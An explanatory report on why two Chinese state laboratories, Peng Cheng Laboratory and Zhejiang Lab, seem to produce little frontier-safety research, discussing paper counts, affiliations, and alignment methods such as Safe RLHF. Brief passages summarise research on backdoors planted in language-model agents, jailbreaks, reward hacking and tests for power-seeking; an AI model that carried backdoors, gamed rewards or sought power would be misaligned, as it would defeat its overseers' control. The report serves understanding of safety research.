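# Why Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab Produce Little Frontier-Safety Research

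## The two laboratories and what counts as frontier-safety research

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou are large state-backed Chinese research laboratories that run big computing systems and train AI models. Local governments founded them about half a year apart, in 2017 and 2018, hoping they would become national-level research institutions. Accounts of Chinese work on AI alignment (making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend) or on catastrophic risks from AI seldom mention either laboratory. Whether they really do little of this work depends partly on what one counts as part of it. This is easy to misjudge from Chinese usage, because one Chinese word covers both AI safety and AI security.

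### Peng Cheng Laboratory

The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a short profile by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The laboratory's own recruitment notice on China University Jobs, *Peng Cheng Laboratory*, gives the starting date as March 2018.

Peng Cheng Laboratory is also called the Guangdong provincial laboratory of cyberspace science and technology. On 22 December 2017 Guangdong launched its first four provincial laboratories, including a cyberspace laboratory in Shenzhen. 徐, 吴 and colleagues (2017), who covered the launch for a Guangdong news site, do not yet use the name Peng Cheng, but the city, the field and Peng Cheng's start date three months later all fit. Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus led the project, alongside Tsinghua University, Peking University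 and three universities in Shenzhen. The other partners included the city's supercomputing centre, a state aerospace group, Tencent, and the network-equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

Peng Cheng's legal form is less clear. MERICS calls it a "new type of research and development institution", and the laboratory describes itself in nearly the same words, but the phrase refers to how a laboratory is run and doesn't specify how the state has registered it. Guangming Laboratory, a later Guangdong provincial laboratory for AI and the digital economy, is also in Shenzhen. According to a recruitment notice, 光明实验室 (2022), it is a public institution (事业单位), a state body that provides services such as research or teaching outside the civil service. The province does the overall planning, and the city builds and runs the laboratory. Peng Cheng probably has a similar arrangement, though this is an inference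 from Guangming's.

Peng Cheng Laboratory is in Shenzhen's Nanshan district. MERICS names Gao Wen (高文) as director, in a profile recent enough to mention DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. One of his aims is to redesign the "city brain", a computer system for managing a city, so that it needs less computing power. MERICS reports about 410 scientists, but only in disciplines designated as frontier and strategic, so the total must be higher by some unknown amount. The laboratory says it has 31 academicians, who are members of China's national academies.

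Peng Cheng Laboratory's stated research directions are network communication, cyberspace and "network intelligence", and its stated mission is chiefly to serve the national strategy for broadband and new networks. AI is one part of this network-focused programme. When the laboratory advertised 30 doctoral places with the Southern University of Science and Technology, the terms linked thesis research to the major national tasks it had taken on (鹏城实验室, 2021). Its computing system, the Cloud Brain, won a first-class national science and technology progress award (卢, *“鹏城云脑”获国家科技进步奖一等奖*, 2026), and the system's third version led the IO500 ranking of storage performance in June 2026 (人民网, *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研*, 2026).

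### Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang Lab opened on 6 September 2017. China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017) lists its joint investors as the Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba. A later Yicai Global report on a change of director mentions only the province and the university. That looks like an omission, since the laboratory still describes itself as jointly run by all three in a 2025 internship advert, Hangzhou Talent Group's *算法 “数字建筑师”*.

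This partnership produced an unusual legal form. In its recruitment notice for 2020, the laboratory (之江实验室) described itself as a mixed-ownership public institution directly under the province, the first of its kind in the country. Yuan Jixin, a deputy director at the time of the founding, told newspaper reporters that mixed ownership and public institutions were both common enough, but nobody had combined them (王, 吴 and 柯, 2017, *底气十足的之江实验室首场校招不设人数上限*). He said the laboratory wanted public status because the goal was to create a national laboratory, and a state undertaking needed the state's guarantee.

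The laboratory was first in Hangzhou's Artificial Intelligence Town. By July 2026 it was in the Chengxi science corridor on the city's western side, according to an account of a press visit published by the state news agency Xinhua (徐 and 黄, 2026, *活力中国调研行丨探访之江实验室*). Its first director was Zhu Shiqiang. In July 2023 the province replaced him with Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business and had earlier worked at Microsoft Research Asia. Wang still held the post in September 2026, when Zhejiang Daily interviewed him (丁, 祝 and 吕, 2026, *下一个十年，杭州技术创新的锚点是科学数据*). He too had worked on the city brain, developing one with Hangzhou's support about ten years earlier.

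Yicai Global reported that the laboratory had 2,200 staff when Wang took over and that more than 90 per cent of the researchers held doctorates. Some staff also belong to Zhejiang University (浙江大学). The university's rules allow a researcher from the laboratory to hold a part-time university post for one to three years, normally spending one to three months of each year there. University teachers can also hold a second post at the laboratory. These joint appointments affect any count of research output, because a paper by someone with two posts can carry both institutions' names.

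Zhejiang Lab's research fields appear to have changed more than Peng Cheng's. Zhejiang Lab opened with five: network computing, AI, information security, "barrier-free perception", and smart manufacturing with robotics. By 2022 the range was wider, and a call for proposals issued with the China Computer Federation, CCF (2022), ran from knowledge-driven AI to acoustics and two-legged robots. In July 2023, the month of Wang's appointment, the laboratory began what it calls its "second founding". *改革进行时丨之江实验室的“二次创业”*, a profile in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (江, 2026), describes how the leadership replaced 32 research centres with 8 and decided to focus solely on intelligent computing, with AI for science as its main use. Wang told Xinhua that the laboratory's work is to let AI foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many tasks) help researchers around the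 world.

### Provincial laboratory, national laboratory, new-type research institution

These three labels answer different questions about a laboratory, and one body can carry more than one of them.

A provincial laboratory gets its mandate from a province, while a national laboratory ranks higher and gets its mandate from the central government. In Guangdong, 徐 and colleagues reported in 2017, the provincial government leads, the host city organises, and the declared purpose was to form a "reserve team" that might later produce national laboratories. The province planned to launch provincial laboratories in batches up to 2020, each when it was ready. A new-type research institution is a state-backed body managed with more freedom over hiring and funding than a traditional public institute. Both Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab use the term for themselves.

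Peng Cheng's rank is less clear. It began as a provincial laboratory. In a job advert, it now calls itself an important part of the "national strategic science and technology forces", the official phrase for research bodies that serve state priorities, and MERICS discusses it as part of China's national laboratory system. Neither source cites a central government decision that made it a national laboratory. It may well have that rank, but the claim needs better evidence.

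Zhejiang Lab is easier to classify. It is probably still a provincial laboratory with national ambitions. Yuan wanted a national laboratory in 2017, and in 江's profile nine years later, the laboratory's Communist Party secretary, Tong Guili, still speaks of striving to build a national strategic force in intelligent computing, which suggests that the laboratory has not yet gained national status.

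### What frontier-safety research includes

Frontier-safety research aims to prevent severe harm, through misuse or loss of human control, from the most capable general-purpose AI models or from specialised models with dangerous capabilities. This definition is close to the one in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey of Chinese research and policy that sorts systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do. The survey covers large general models and narrow models for work such as bioengineering, but excludes the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the protein-structure model AlphaFold and the early language model GPT-3. Its examples of general models that qualified were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which the most capable models have since far surpassed.

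The part about specialised models is important for Zhejiang Lab, which worked with a research institute of the genomics company BGI to train Genos, a model of the human genome with about ten billion parameters. Someone would have to test what Genos can do to tell whether it belongs with the bioengineering tools or with AlphaFold, and that test would itself be frontier-safety research. So a laboratory focused on AI for science can do frontier-safety research even if it has no interest in chatbots.

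Concordia AI's survey has examples of each main kind of work. In alignment, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy built a library of safety guidelines and combined them with a language model's inputs to give the model relevant rules to follow when it answered. They meant this to improve on Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles.

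A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone do serious damage. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench, which Concordia AI lists among the laboratory's evaluations of misuse, has more than 200 questions on categories including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, malware and the management of critical infrastructure. A list of questions is a fairly weak test of dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge. But SALAD-Bench does study the harm that a capable model could enable.

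Loss-of-control research studies whether a model might act against the wishes of the people in charge of it. A group at Tianjin University built OpenEval, a set of tests whose topics include self-awareness, cooperation with other AI systems and "power-seeking", a tendency to gain influence or resources beyond what a task requires.

Much other work on AI risks falls outside the definition. Content moderation keeps illegal, offensive or politically unwelcome material out of a model's output. Data protection keeps personal or confidential information safe, and network security protects computer systems from intruders. These can be hard technical problems, and failures can hurt people, but they don't usually involve severe harm from what a highly capable model can do or tries to do. Concordia AI applied this distinction to China's industry associations, several of which had set up projects on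 AI safety and security by 2024, and found that they were concerned mainly with content and data.

Frontier-safety research partly overlaps with security research. Concordia AI includes research on the misuse of frontier models for cyberattacks and on how well such models withstand attempts to trick them. It excludes the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the security of a model's data and the physical security of the sites where developers build AI. Whether a study counts depends more on its research question than on the equipment or department involved. Peng Cheng's cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, serves network security when people train on it. If researchers used it to measure how well an AI model could break into systems on its own, the results would count as frontier-safety research.

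### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety (preventing harm by a system) and security (protecting a system from attack). The phrase 人工智能安全, "AI anquan", therefore covers alignment and tests for power-seeking as well as encryption, data protection and defence against hackers. When the context leaves the meaning unclear, Concordia AI translates the phrase as "AI safety/security".

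Anquan can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes the two laboratories' work easy to misclassify in English. Information security was one of Zhejiang Lab's five founding fields, and the 2022 call with the China Computer Federation had a heading for cryptography and privacy computing (computing on data without exposing it), the only one of its eight headings about security. A Chinese reader could fairly describe such projects as anquan research, but if a translator rendered this as "AI safety", the laboratory might seem to have a safety programme that it does not have. A translator can also make the opposite mistake by writing "security" for a project that studies dangerous capabilities. A laboratory can therefore report a great deal of AI anquan work and almost no frontier-safety research, and readers can tell the difference only from the content of the individual projects and papers.

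There are several possible reasons why two laboratories with large computing systems and their own models appear to publish so little on frontier safety. Their founders may have assigned them other missions, or the bodies that fund and assess them may reward other results. Security work may take up their effort or prevent them from publishing some findings. The authorities may have left safety research to other institutions, above all Shanghai AI Laboratory. Joint appointments and loose categories may also hide some of their output.

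## How much safety research they publish, and how it is counted

Concordia AI keeps the closest thing to a census of Chinese frontier-safety papers. Its database, which starts in April 2023, covers preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. That comes to roughly 130 papers for the whole country over those 13 months.

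Alignment was the most common subject. Many other papers dealt with robustness, which includes a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions). Few papers dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The database also covers tests for dangerous abilities and wider risks such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse.

### Who made the list

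To find out who led this work, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where the senior researchers who guide a study usually appear. It calls these researchers anchor authors. It counted a research group as "key" if at least one member was an anchor author on at least three papers in the database.

Eleven groups passed, and ten of them can be identified with confidence. Peking University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had two each, while Fudan University, Microsoft Research Asia, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Laboratory had one each. The eleventh was probably Tianjin University's language-processing laboratory, since *The State of AI Safety in China* describes the laboratory's tests for power-seeking and its work on values across languages. Neither Peng Cheng Laboratory nor Zhejiang Lab is among the ten, and Concordia AI doesn't credit either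 with any of the notable papers it describes.

Most of China's big AI developers were missing too, which weakens this evidence. Concordia AI counted only two private company laboratories among the 11, ByteDance's and Microsoft's, so Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei had no key group either. Zhejiang University isn't among the ten. The two state laboratories stand out mainly in comparison with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is itself unusual.

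Which groups make the list also depends heavily on how many papers Concordia AI requires. Its October 2023 list had 13 groups. For the 2024 edition, it raised the requirement to three papers in the past year, dropped five groups that fell short, merged two at Tsinghua and added four new ones.

The three-paper rule applies to individual researchers, which works against institutions whose safety work is spread across many people. A laboratory where ten senior researchers each guided two safety papers a year would publish 20 papers and have no key group, while a small university team whose professor guided three would have one. A body as large as Zhejiang Lab could easily have several people who occasionally write on safety. Absence from the list can therefore show that a laboratory has no established safety group, but not that it publishes no safety research.

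### Later figures

The number of papers published each month levelled off soon after the spring of 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports an average of 18 a month in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. The number of key groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December while monthly output held steady, which Concordia AI took as a possible sign that more researchers were making frontier safety their main subject.

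The review does not name the 24 groups. Most of the 13 additional groups, meaning at least seven, were university laboratories, and three were private companies. If none of the original groups had dropped out, at most three of the additional groups were neither, and Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab could be one of these.

These figures are nearly two years old. Concordia AI released a 2026 edition of its survey, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026. The 24 groups from December 2024 are a poor guide to which groups would qualify now, and the two laboratories' apparent absence in spring 2024 does not show that they are absent in 2026.

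The more recent *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, attributes roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database to Shanghai AI Laboratory. That would be nearly two papers a month at the 2024 rate. The article names Shanghai AI Laboratory among China's largest AI safety institutions, along with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a government think tank), and TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. None of the four works mainly on safety, so a broad mission doesn't by itself keep an institution out of the field. Any explanation based on what Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab were set up to do has to account for this.

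Counting papers also misses work that takes another form. TC260 published a 90-page report on the risks of autonomous AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), as described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Someone who spends a year on a document like that may have no paper to show for it. Concordia AI tracks tests of models separately, and its 2024 review mentions more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations. At least three government-backed research institutions had published evaluations or benchmarks on frontier safety. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.)

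### What the exclusions remove

Concordia AI counted only papers about frontier models, which in practice meant large models and AI models for scientific research. It wanted a clearly defined set that it could be confident about, but *The State of AI Safety in China* acknowledges that this excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. Concordia AI says interpretability's share is small partly because much of this research uses models below the frontier, which are easier to analyze. A laboratory's research on how small image classifiers fail would not count toward its total, even if the methods later proved useful on large models.

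Concordia AI's exclusion of AI security probably matters more for Peng Cheng, because work on network defence or data protection doesn't count towards the lab's total. Concordia AI also left out lethal autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks.

But much research that sounds like security does count. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a system misbehave, in agents built on language models. The attacks often succeeded against agents that shopped on the web or used software tools. A Tsinghua group used a simulated team of attackers to probe different levels and roles in systems of several cooperating agents. *The State of AI Safety in China* includes both studies. A cybersecurity laboratory could do either kind of work without changing its field much.

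Zhejiang Lab could study the safety of models for science such as Genos. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China studied how to control the misuse of AI in chemistry and built a set of adversarial tests for it. In 2024, other Chinese researchers examined the risks of language-model agents in science and tested model safety in chemistry and across a range of scientific tasks. Concordia AI expected that advances in AI for science might draw more people to safety research.

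So the exclusions may leave out much of what the two laboratories publish under the heading of anquan. But they don't explain a shortage of papers on the laboratories' own large models, because Concordia AI would have counted those papers.

### Looking for the laboratories' own papers

The direct test would be to collect the frontier-safety papers of 2025 and 2026 and check which ones list either laboratory as an affiliation. This is hard to do on arXiv, where most AI researchers post their preprints, because users can search titles, abstracts and authors' names, but most entries don't record where the authors work. A search for alignment, jailbreaks, agent safety, interpretability or biological misuse returns papers from all over the world, and each one has to be opened to find the affiliations on its first page. Adding "Peng Cheng Laboratory" to the search can return nothing even when the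 laboratory's researchers have written a dozen relevant papers.

Inconsistent names also make the labs' papers harder to count. Authors may write Peng Cheng or Pengcheng, Laboratory or Lab. Zhejiang Lab's Chinese name is 之江实验室, and 之江 is pronounced Zhijiang, so a literal transcription doesn't match the name of the province, Zhejiang (浙江). A search for "Zhejiang" and "laboratory" also returns university laboratories elsewhere in the province.

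Topic searches alone can't show that the laboratories have published no safety research, and the evidence so far includes no reliable count of their safety papers. They share so many researchers with universities that it would be surprising if neither laboratory's name appeared on any paper about alignment or jailbreaks. The number of such papers they led is probably more important than the number that carry their names.

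### How joint appointments change the count

An invented example shows how much joint appointments can affect the result. Suppose that a laboratory and a neighbouring university together produce ten frontier-safety papers:

- Full-time laboratory staff write two papers by themselves.
- A laboratory engineer is first author of one paper, and the last authors are university professors.
- University students are first authors of four papers. The last author of each is the same professor, whose main post is at the university but who also has a laboratory post and prints both names.
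- University researchers lead two papers, and a laboratory employee appears in the middle of the author list, perhaps because that person ran the computing.
- University researchers write one paper by themselves.

The number of papers that belong to the laboratory then depends on the rule:

| Papers | Total | Any affiliation | First author's main post | Anchor author, every printed affiliation | Anchor author, main post only |
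|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Laboratory engineer first, university professors last | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| University student first, professor with two posts last | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory employee in the middle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| University researchers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Credited to the laboratory** | **10** | **9** | **3** | **6** | **2** |

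The laboratory can count nine of the ten papers in its annual report because its name is on them, although it led only two. If the university also counts every paper with its name on it, it gets eight, and the two institutions together report 17 papers because both count the joint ones.

Concordia AI's rule for key groups could also leave a laboratory off the list even though its name appears on nine out of ten papers. A group needs three papers to qualify. The professor with two posts is an anchor author of four, so the professor's group qualifies, but Concordia AI might file it under the professor's main employer, the university. The laboratory would then have no key group, because its full-time staff have only two papers of their own.

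Counting any affiliation is a reasonable way to learn whether a laboratory's people or computers contribute to safety research at all. The main posts of the first and anchor authors are better evidence of whether its managers have chosen to support such research. Authors seldom state in a paper which of their posts is the main one, so whoever does the count has to look it up.

Printed affiliations also give both posts equal prominence, even if one of them takes up only a month or two of the year.

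### DeepSeek-R1-Safe and the two Zhejiangs

DeepSeek-R1-Safe is a version of DeepSeek's R1 model made by Huawei and Zhejiang University. A reader could mistakenly count it as Zhejiang Lab's safety work because the university and the laboratory have similar English names, the university is one of the laboratory's founders, and some people work at both.

The university helps run the laboratory, but that doesn't mean the laboratory takes part in all the university's work. Crediting Zhejiang Lab would require evidence that its staff worked on the model as part of their laboratory jobs, or that it supplied money or computing. If one developer held a joint appointment at the laboratory, that would justify including it in a count by any affiliation, but not calling it a leader of the project. The two institutions are harder to confuse in Chinese, where the university is 浙江大学 and the laboratory is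 之江实验室.

The word "Safe" also doesn't show whether this is content moderation or frontier-safety research. If a project does both, only the part about severe harm should be counted.

### The 2021 article on artificial general intelligence

The best evidence against complete indifference is a 2021 article on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, and Huang Tiejun, both members of a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, published it with several colleagues.

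The article took these risks seriously and surveyed possible ways to align such a system, drawing on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom divides countermeasures into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world or adding tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection tries to shape the system's goals so that it wouldn't cause harm even if it could. Bostrom doubted that anyone could confine a system much more intelligent than humans for long, so he considered its motivation the deeper problem.

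Gao, Huang and their colleagues also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that framed worries about accidents as research problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is supervising a system when people can check only a fraction of its work. The article also cited *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on the future of AI.

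The article acknowledged that AGI safety had received relatively little attention in China. It recommended that China study the international debate on AGI policy, draw on current legal and ethical research, and promptly examine in more depth what its own policy should contain. That year Huang also endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should remain uncertain about what people want and defer to them.

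The article makes it hard to argue that Peng Cheng's leadership had never heard of the alignment problem or regarded it as a foreign fantasy, so ignorance is a poor explanation for a low output. It is much weaker evidence about the laboratory's research, since a director can write about a risk without setting up a team to work on it. Concordia AI's database wouldn't include the article anyway, because it appeared two years before the period the database covers.

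### Alignment work on a Peng Cheng model

A second piece of counter-evidence is closer to actual research. Yang Yaodong, an alignment researcher at Peking University, reportedly led the alignment of one of Peng Cheng Laboratory's own language models, which has 33 billion parameters. The details remain unconfirmed, including which method Yang's team used and whether anyone published the results.

His team's known methods suggest what the work could have involved. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, a rather promotional page aimed at companies, lists a dataset called BeaverTails, a training method called Safe RLHF and a correction model called Aligner.

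Safe RLHF builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This single score mixes helpfulness with safety. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be very helpful to the person who asked it but unsafe, so annotators have to trade one quality against the other in a single judgement.

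BeaverTails separates the two judgements, and Safe RLHF uses such data to train two scoring models. One gives a reward *R* for helpfulness and the other a cost *C* for harm. Developers then train the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit *d*:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The training procedure combines the two scores into one quantity, E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*), and adjusts the weight λ during training. λ rises when the model's answers are too harmful, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls when they are within the limit, which makes helpfulness count for more again. Developers therefore don't have to guess the right balance in advance. But the method depends on the cost model, which may not penalize a kind of harm that the annotators never considered.

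Aligner, by contrast, leaves the large model unchanged. It is a separate, usually smaller model that reads a question and the large model's answer, then writes a corrected version. Its developers train it on pairs of original and improved answers. This is a form of what *The State of AI Safety in China* calls weak-to-strong correction, one of the subjects on which it cites Yang's papers.

Either approach could suit a Peng Cheng model, but the division of labour would differ. Safe RLHF changes the large model's own parameters, so Yang's team would have needed access to them and substantial computing power, probably Peng Cheng's. With Aligner, the university could have built the correction model largely by itself and applied it to the laboratory model's outputs. Laboratory staff might therefore have learned a lot about alignment from a project using Safe RLHF, but rather little from one using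 Aligner.

The model's size wouldn't have kept a paper out of Concordia AI's database, since Llama 2 qualified as a frontier model and its versions ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But alignment work doesn't always lead to a paper. Developers routinely align a language model before they release it, often with methods that others have already published, and may describe the work in a few lines of a technical report. If Yang's team did this for Peng Cheng, the laboratory had a practical use for alignment and relied on a university partner that mainly does alignment research. If the team also wrote a paper with Yang as its senior author, a count based on Yang's main post would credit it to Peking University, and Peng Cheng would appear only in a count that included any affiliation.

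## What the laboratories were set up to build

If Peng Cheng Laboratory did leave alignment to a university partner, its origins may help explain why. Both laboratories began with large computing facilities and national technology projects, and much of their work on AI models grew out of these. If their missions explain the shortage of frontier-safety papers, signs of this should appear in the tasks they took on, the teams they formed and what they did with their models.

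### Peng Cheng's computing systems

Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, described the laboratory's task in a presentation for the United Nations telecommunication agency's AI for Good programme. His slides, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*, include figures up to mid-2021. They begin and end with the aim to "provide computing power, data, and model for AI community". Gao required enough computing power to train large models, plentiful but protected data, and open-source models.

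He didn't mention alignment, misuse of models or loss of control. This is fairly weak evidence that Peng Cheng had no safety programme, because a talk about infrastructure can leave out a laboratory's other work. Still, a UN programme called AI for Good would have been a natural place to mention one.

The computing power came from Cloud Brain II, which Peng Cheng developed with Huawei. When the partners installed it in an industrial park in Nanshan in September 2020, they hoped to reach 1,000 petaflops, or 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). Gao's slides list 4,096 of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processors and 2,048 ordinary processors in the finished system. Each Ascend chip can do up to 256 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 4,096 of them have a theoretical peak of about 1.05 × 10<sup>18</sup>.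 Real training runs are slower.

Cloud Brain II was also a test of whether China could train large models on its own chips. According to Gao, 1,024 of the system's Ascend processors trained a standard image classifier in 0.65 minutes in June 2021, compared with 0.58 minutes for the same number of Nvidia A100 chips. So Peng Cheng's hardware was competitive then, at least for that task.

Hardware like this needs software and users, and Peng Cheng worked hard to attract both. It organised events at which developers converted existing AI models to run on MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for AI. By Gao's count, the first three rounds produced more than 70 models, over 60 per cent of all the converted models in MindSpore's public library. The laboratory also used the Cloud Brain for national AI competitions in 2019 and 2020, on topics including ultra-high-definition video, wireless communication,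 satellite images and recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras.

MERICS reports that the system also helped Huawei and Baidu train language models and now runs other developers' models, such as DeepSeek's R1, on Chinese chips. In 2023 the laboratory opened a research platform for astronomy and remote sensing on Cloud Brain II, partly to support the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio telescope. The laboratory described this work in *PengCheng unveiled Nebula System to support international big science projects* (2023).

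Cloud Brain III is the successor whose storage ranking was mentioned earlier. LabIndex's *PCL*, an unsigned web profile, says it has a target of 16 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second and is meant for models with more than ten trillion parameters. The laboratory or its suppliers need to confirm these figures.

Peng Cheng's larger plan is the China Computing Net (中国算力网), which would link computing centres into a national network. On 29 April 2025 Peng Cheng opened a joint computing-network laboratory with the cloud business of China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company. China Telecom would contribute its experience in industrial use and marketing, and Peng Cheng its basic research. The partners wanted to develop and apply domestic technology, train specialists and help industry modernise, according to China Telecom's announcement, *中国电信天翼云携手鹏城实验室成立算力网实验室* (2025).

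Two phrases in the announcement could be mistaken for references to AI safety. It praises the "high security" of China Telecom's cloud and describes the goal of making key technologies "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控). "Controllable" here means that China can make and maintain the technology without depending on foreign suppliers, not that people can control an AI system.

### From PanGu to Peng Cheng Mind

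Peng Cheng's best-known early model was PanGu-alpha, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters. 曾, 苏 and colleagues (2022) list Peng Cheng, Peking University and Huawei as their institutions in *鹏程·盘古*. They trained the model on 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, using MindSpore to divide the work among up to 4,096 processors.

With 200 billion parameters, PanGu was among the largest language models in 2021. Gao compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and emphasised that Peng Cheng had opened PanGu's code, data and model to others while OpenAI offered only a service. He also showed that a 2.6-billion-parameter version of PanGu beat another Chinese model of the same size on most of 16 language tasks, but this doesn't establish how good the 200-billion-parameter version was.

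PanGu was one of five models. The others covered images, combinations of media, translation between many languages, and data arranged as networks. 曾 and colleagues listed further work on PanGu: compressing the model, adapting it with prompts, training it on several tasks at once, and continuing to teach it new material. Such work makes a model cheaper or more useful. Few researchers anywhere were doing safety experiments on models this large at the time, so the absence of safety work in 2022 is less significant than it would be today.

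Peng Cheng Mind (鹏城·脑海) followed, with versions of 7 billion and 200 billion parameters. The 33-billion-parameter model that Yang Yaodong's team reportedly aligned is neither of these, and its place in the series is unclear. Peng Cheng Laboratory developed Mind from PanGu-alpha, according to the model card (a technical description published with a model). The card dates from about the beginning of 2024. By then, the laboratory had trained the larger version on 1.5 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). It was still training the model and was accepting applications for a trial.

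According to an earlier description of the training, also by Peng Cheng Laboratory, the engineers ran 48 copies of the model in parallel, each on a different share of the data. They cut each copy into 18 successive stages and split the calculations in each stage among 4 processors. The training therefore used 48 × 18 × 4 = 3,456 processors, or most of Cloud Brain II.

The laboratory wanted Mind to become a "seed application" (种子应用) for the China Computing Net, one that would attract universities and companies to the network and help Chinese chips and software develop. It may also have wanted a good language model for its own sake, but it said Mind was partly a demonstration of the infrastructure.

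The model card ends with a disclaimer in which Peng Cheng Laboratory says it did its best to make the training data comply with the rules, but declines responsibility for data-security problems, "public opinion risks" and harm from people misleading or misusing the model. So its staff had thought about misuse, at least as a question of liability. The card gives no test results on how easily someone could misuse Mind.

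### Zhejiang Lab's turn to science

Zhejiang Lab's mission is easier to trace because its founding document is public. In *关于成立之江实验室的通知*, a notice dated 21 August 2017, the Zhejiang provincial government told the laboratory to follow national goals, compete to become a national laboratory for network information, and make major research tasks and large scientific facilities its "main line" (主线). An internship advert from Hangzhou Talent Group repeated this formula in 2025, after a change of director and the reorganisation of 2023.

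The province wanted the research to have "high security" and asked for "generalised AI" (泛化人工智能), which it did not define. It did not ask the laboratory to study the safety of advanced AI, though nothing in the notice would have prevented this.

The first teams at Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) followed its stated fields fairly closely. The Zhejiang provincial government's *New Zhejiang Lab research centers to boost AI development* (2018) reports that the laboratory set up five AI research centres in September 2018, for intelligent robots, machine learning, chips, healthcare data and searching cyberspace. In its 2020 recruitment notice, the laboratory regrouped its work under perception, computing, networks and systems, and gave national security, the digital economy and "social governance" as the purposes.

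In 2022 the central project was the "digital reactor" (数字反应堆), a system for combining different kinds of computers. Chips often have different instruction sets, so users may have to rewrite a program to move it from one to another, and computing power goes to waste. The reactor was meant to match each task with suitable computers and algorithms, according to Zhejiang Daily (2022). This is roughly what officials in the province mean by "intelligent computing". *智能计算产业专利导航摘要* (2024), a summary of patents in the field, defines it as finding the right computing power and algorithm for a task at the lowest cost.

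Scientists were among the reactor's intended users. *天文大数据智能计算与服务平台* (张, 2022) describes a laboratory team of 25 that planned to use the reactor to search radio-telescope data for pulsars and short bursts of radio waves. Zhejiang Lab (2026) told an audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, that one centre for earth and space science had about 220 full-time employees by March 2026. The figures cover different units, but this kind of work has clearly grown.

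The centre's staff argue that language is only a small part of what a scientific model has to understand. Much of the evidence in astronomy consists of images, spectra and changes in brightness, and by their estimate 75 per cent of the information in geoscience isn't text. They are therefore building models for each field, including OneAstronomy and GeoGPT, alongside a more general Science Foundation Model. The effort also includes the genome model Genos, which the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang Lab, BGI launch Genos-10B to decode genome's 'dark matter'* (2026) presents as a tool for studying DNA that doesn't code for proteins.

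GeoGPT is a language model for geologists and other earth scientists. Its developers started with leading open-source language models, as the laboratory's director explained in Wang (2024), *GeoGPT, the large earth science language model system*. The ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* identifies these as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Mixtral from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek's R1. The developers then trained them further on geoscience. More recently they have also used the 021 Science Foundation Model, which is probably the laboratory's own.

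The results include some useful tools. The GeoGPT team worked with a group at Purdue University to extract data from nearly 30,000 pages of a 50-volume reference work on fossil invertebrates. A British geologist used GeoGPT to build an AI agent that helps identify more than 4,000 genera of fossil spores and pollen. Both examples come from a promotional article by Xinhua Silk Road, *A "Smart Key" Helps Unravel the Mysteries of Earth* (2026).

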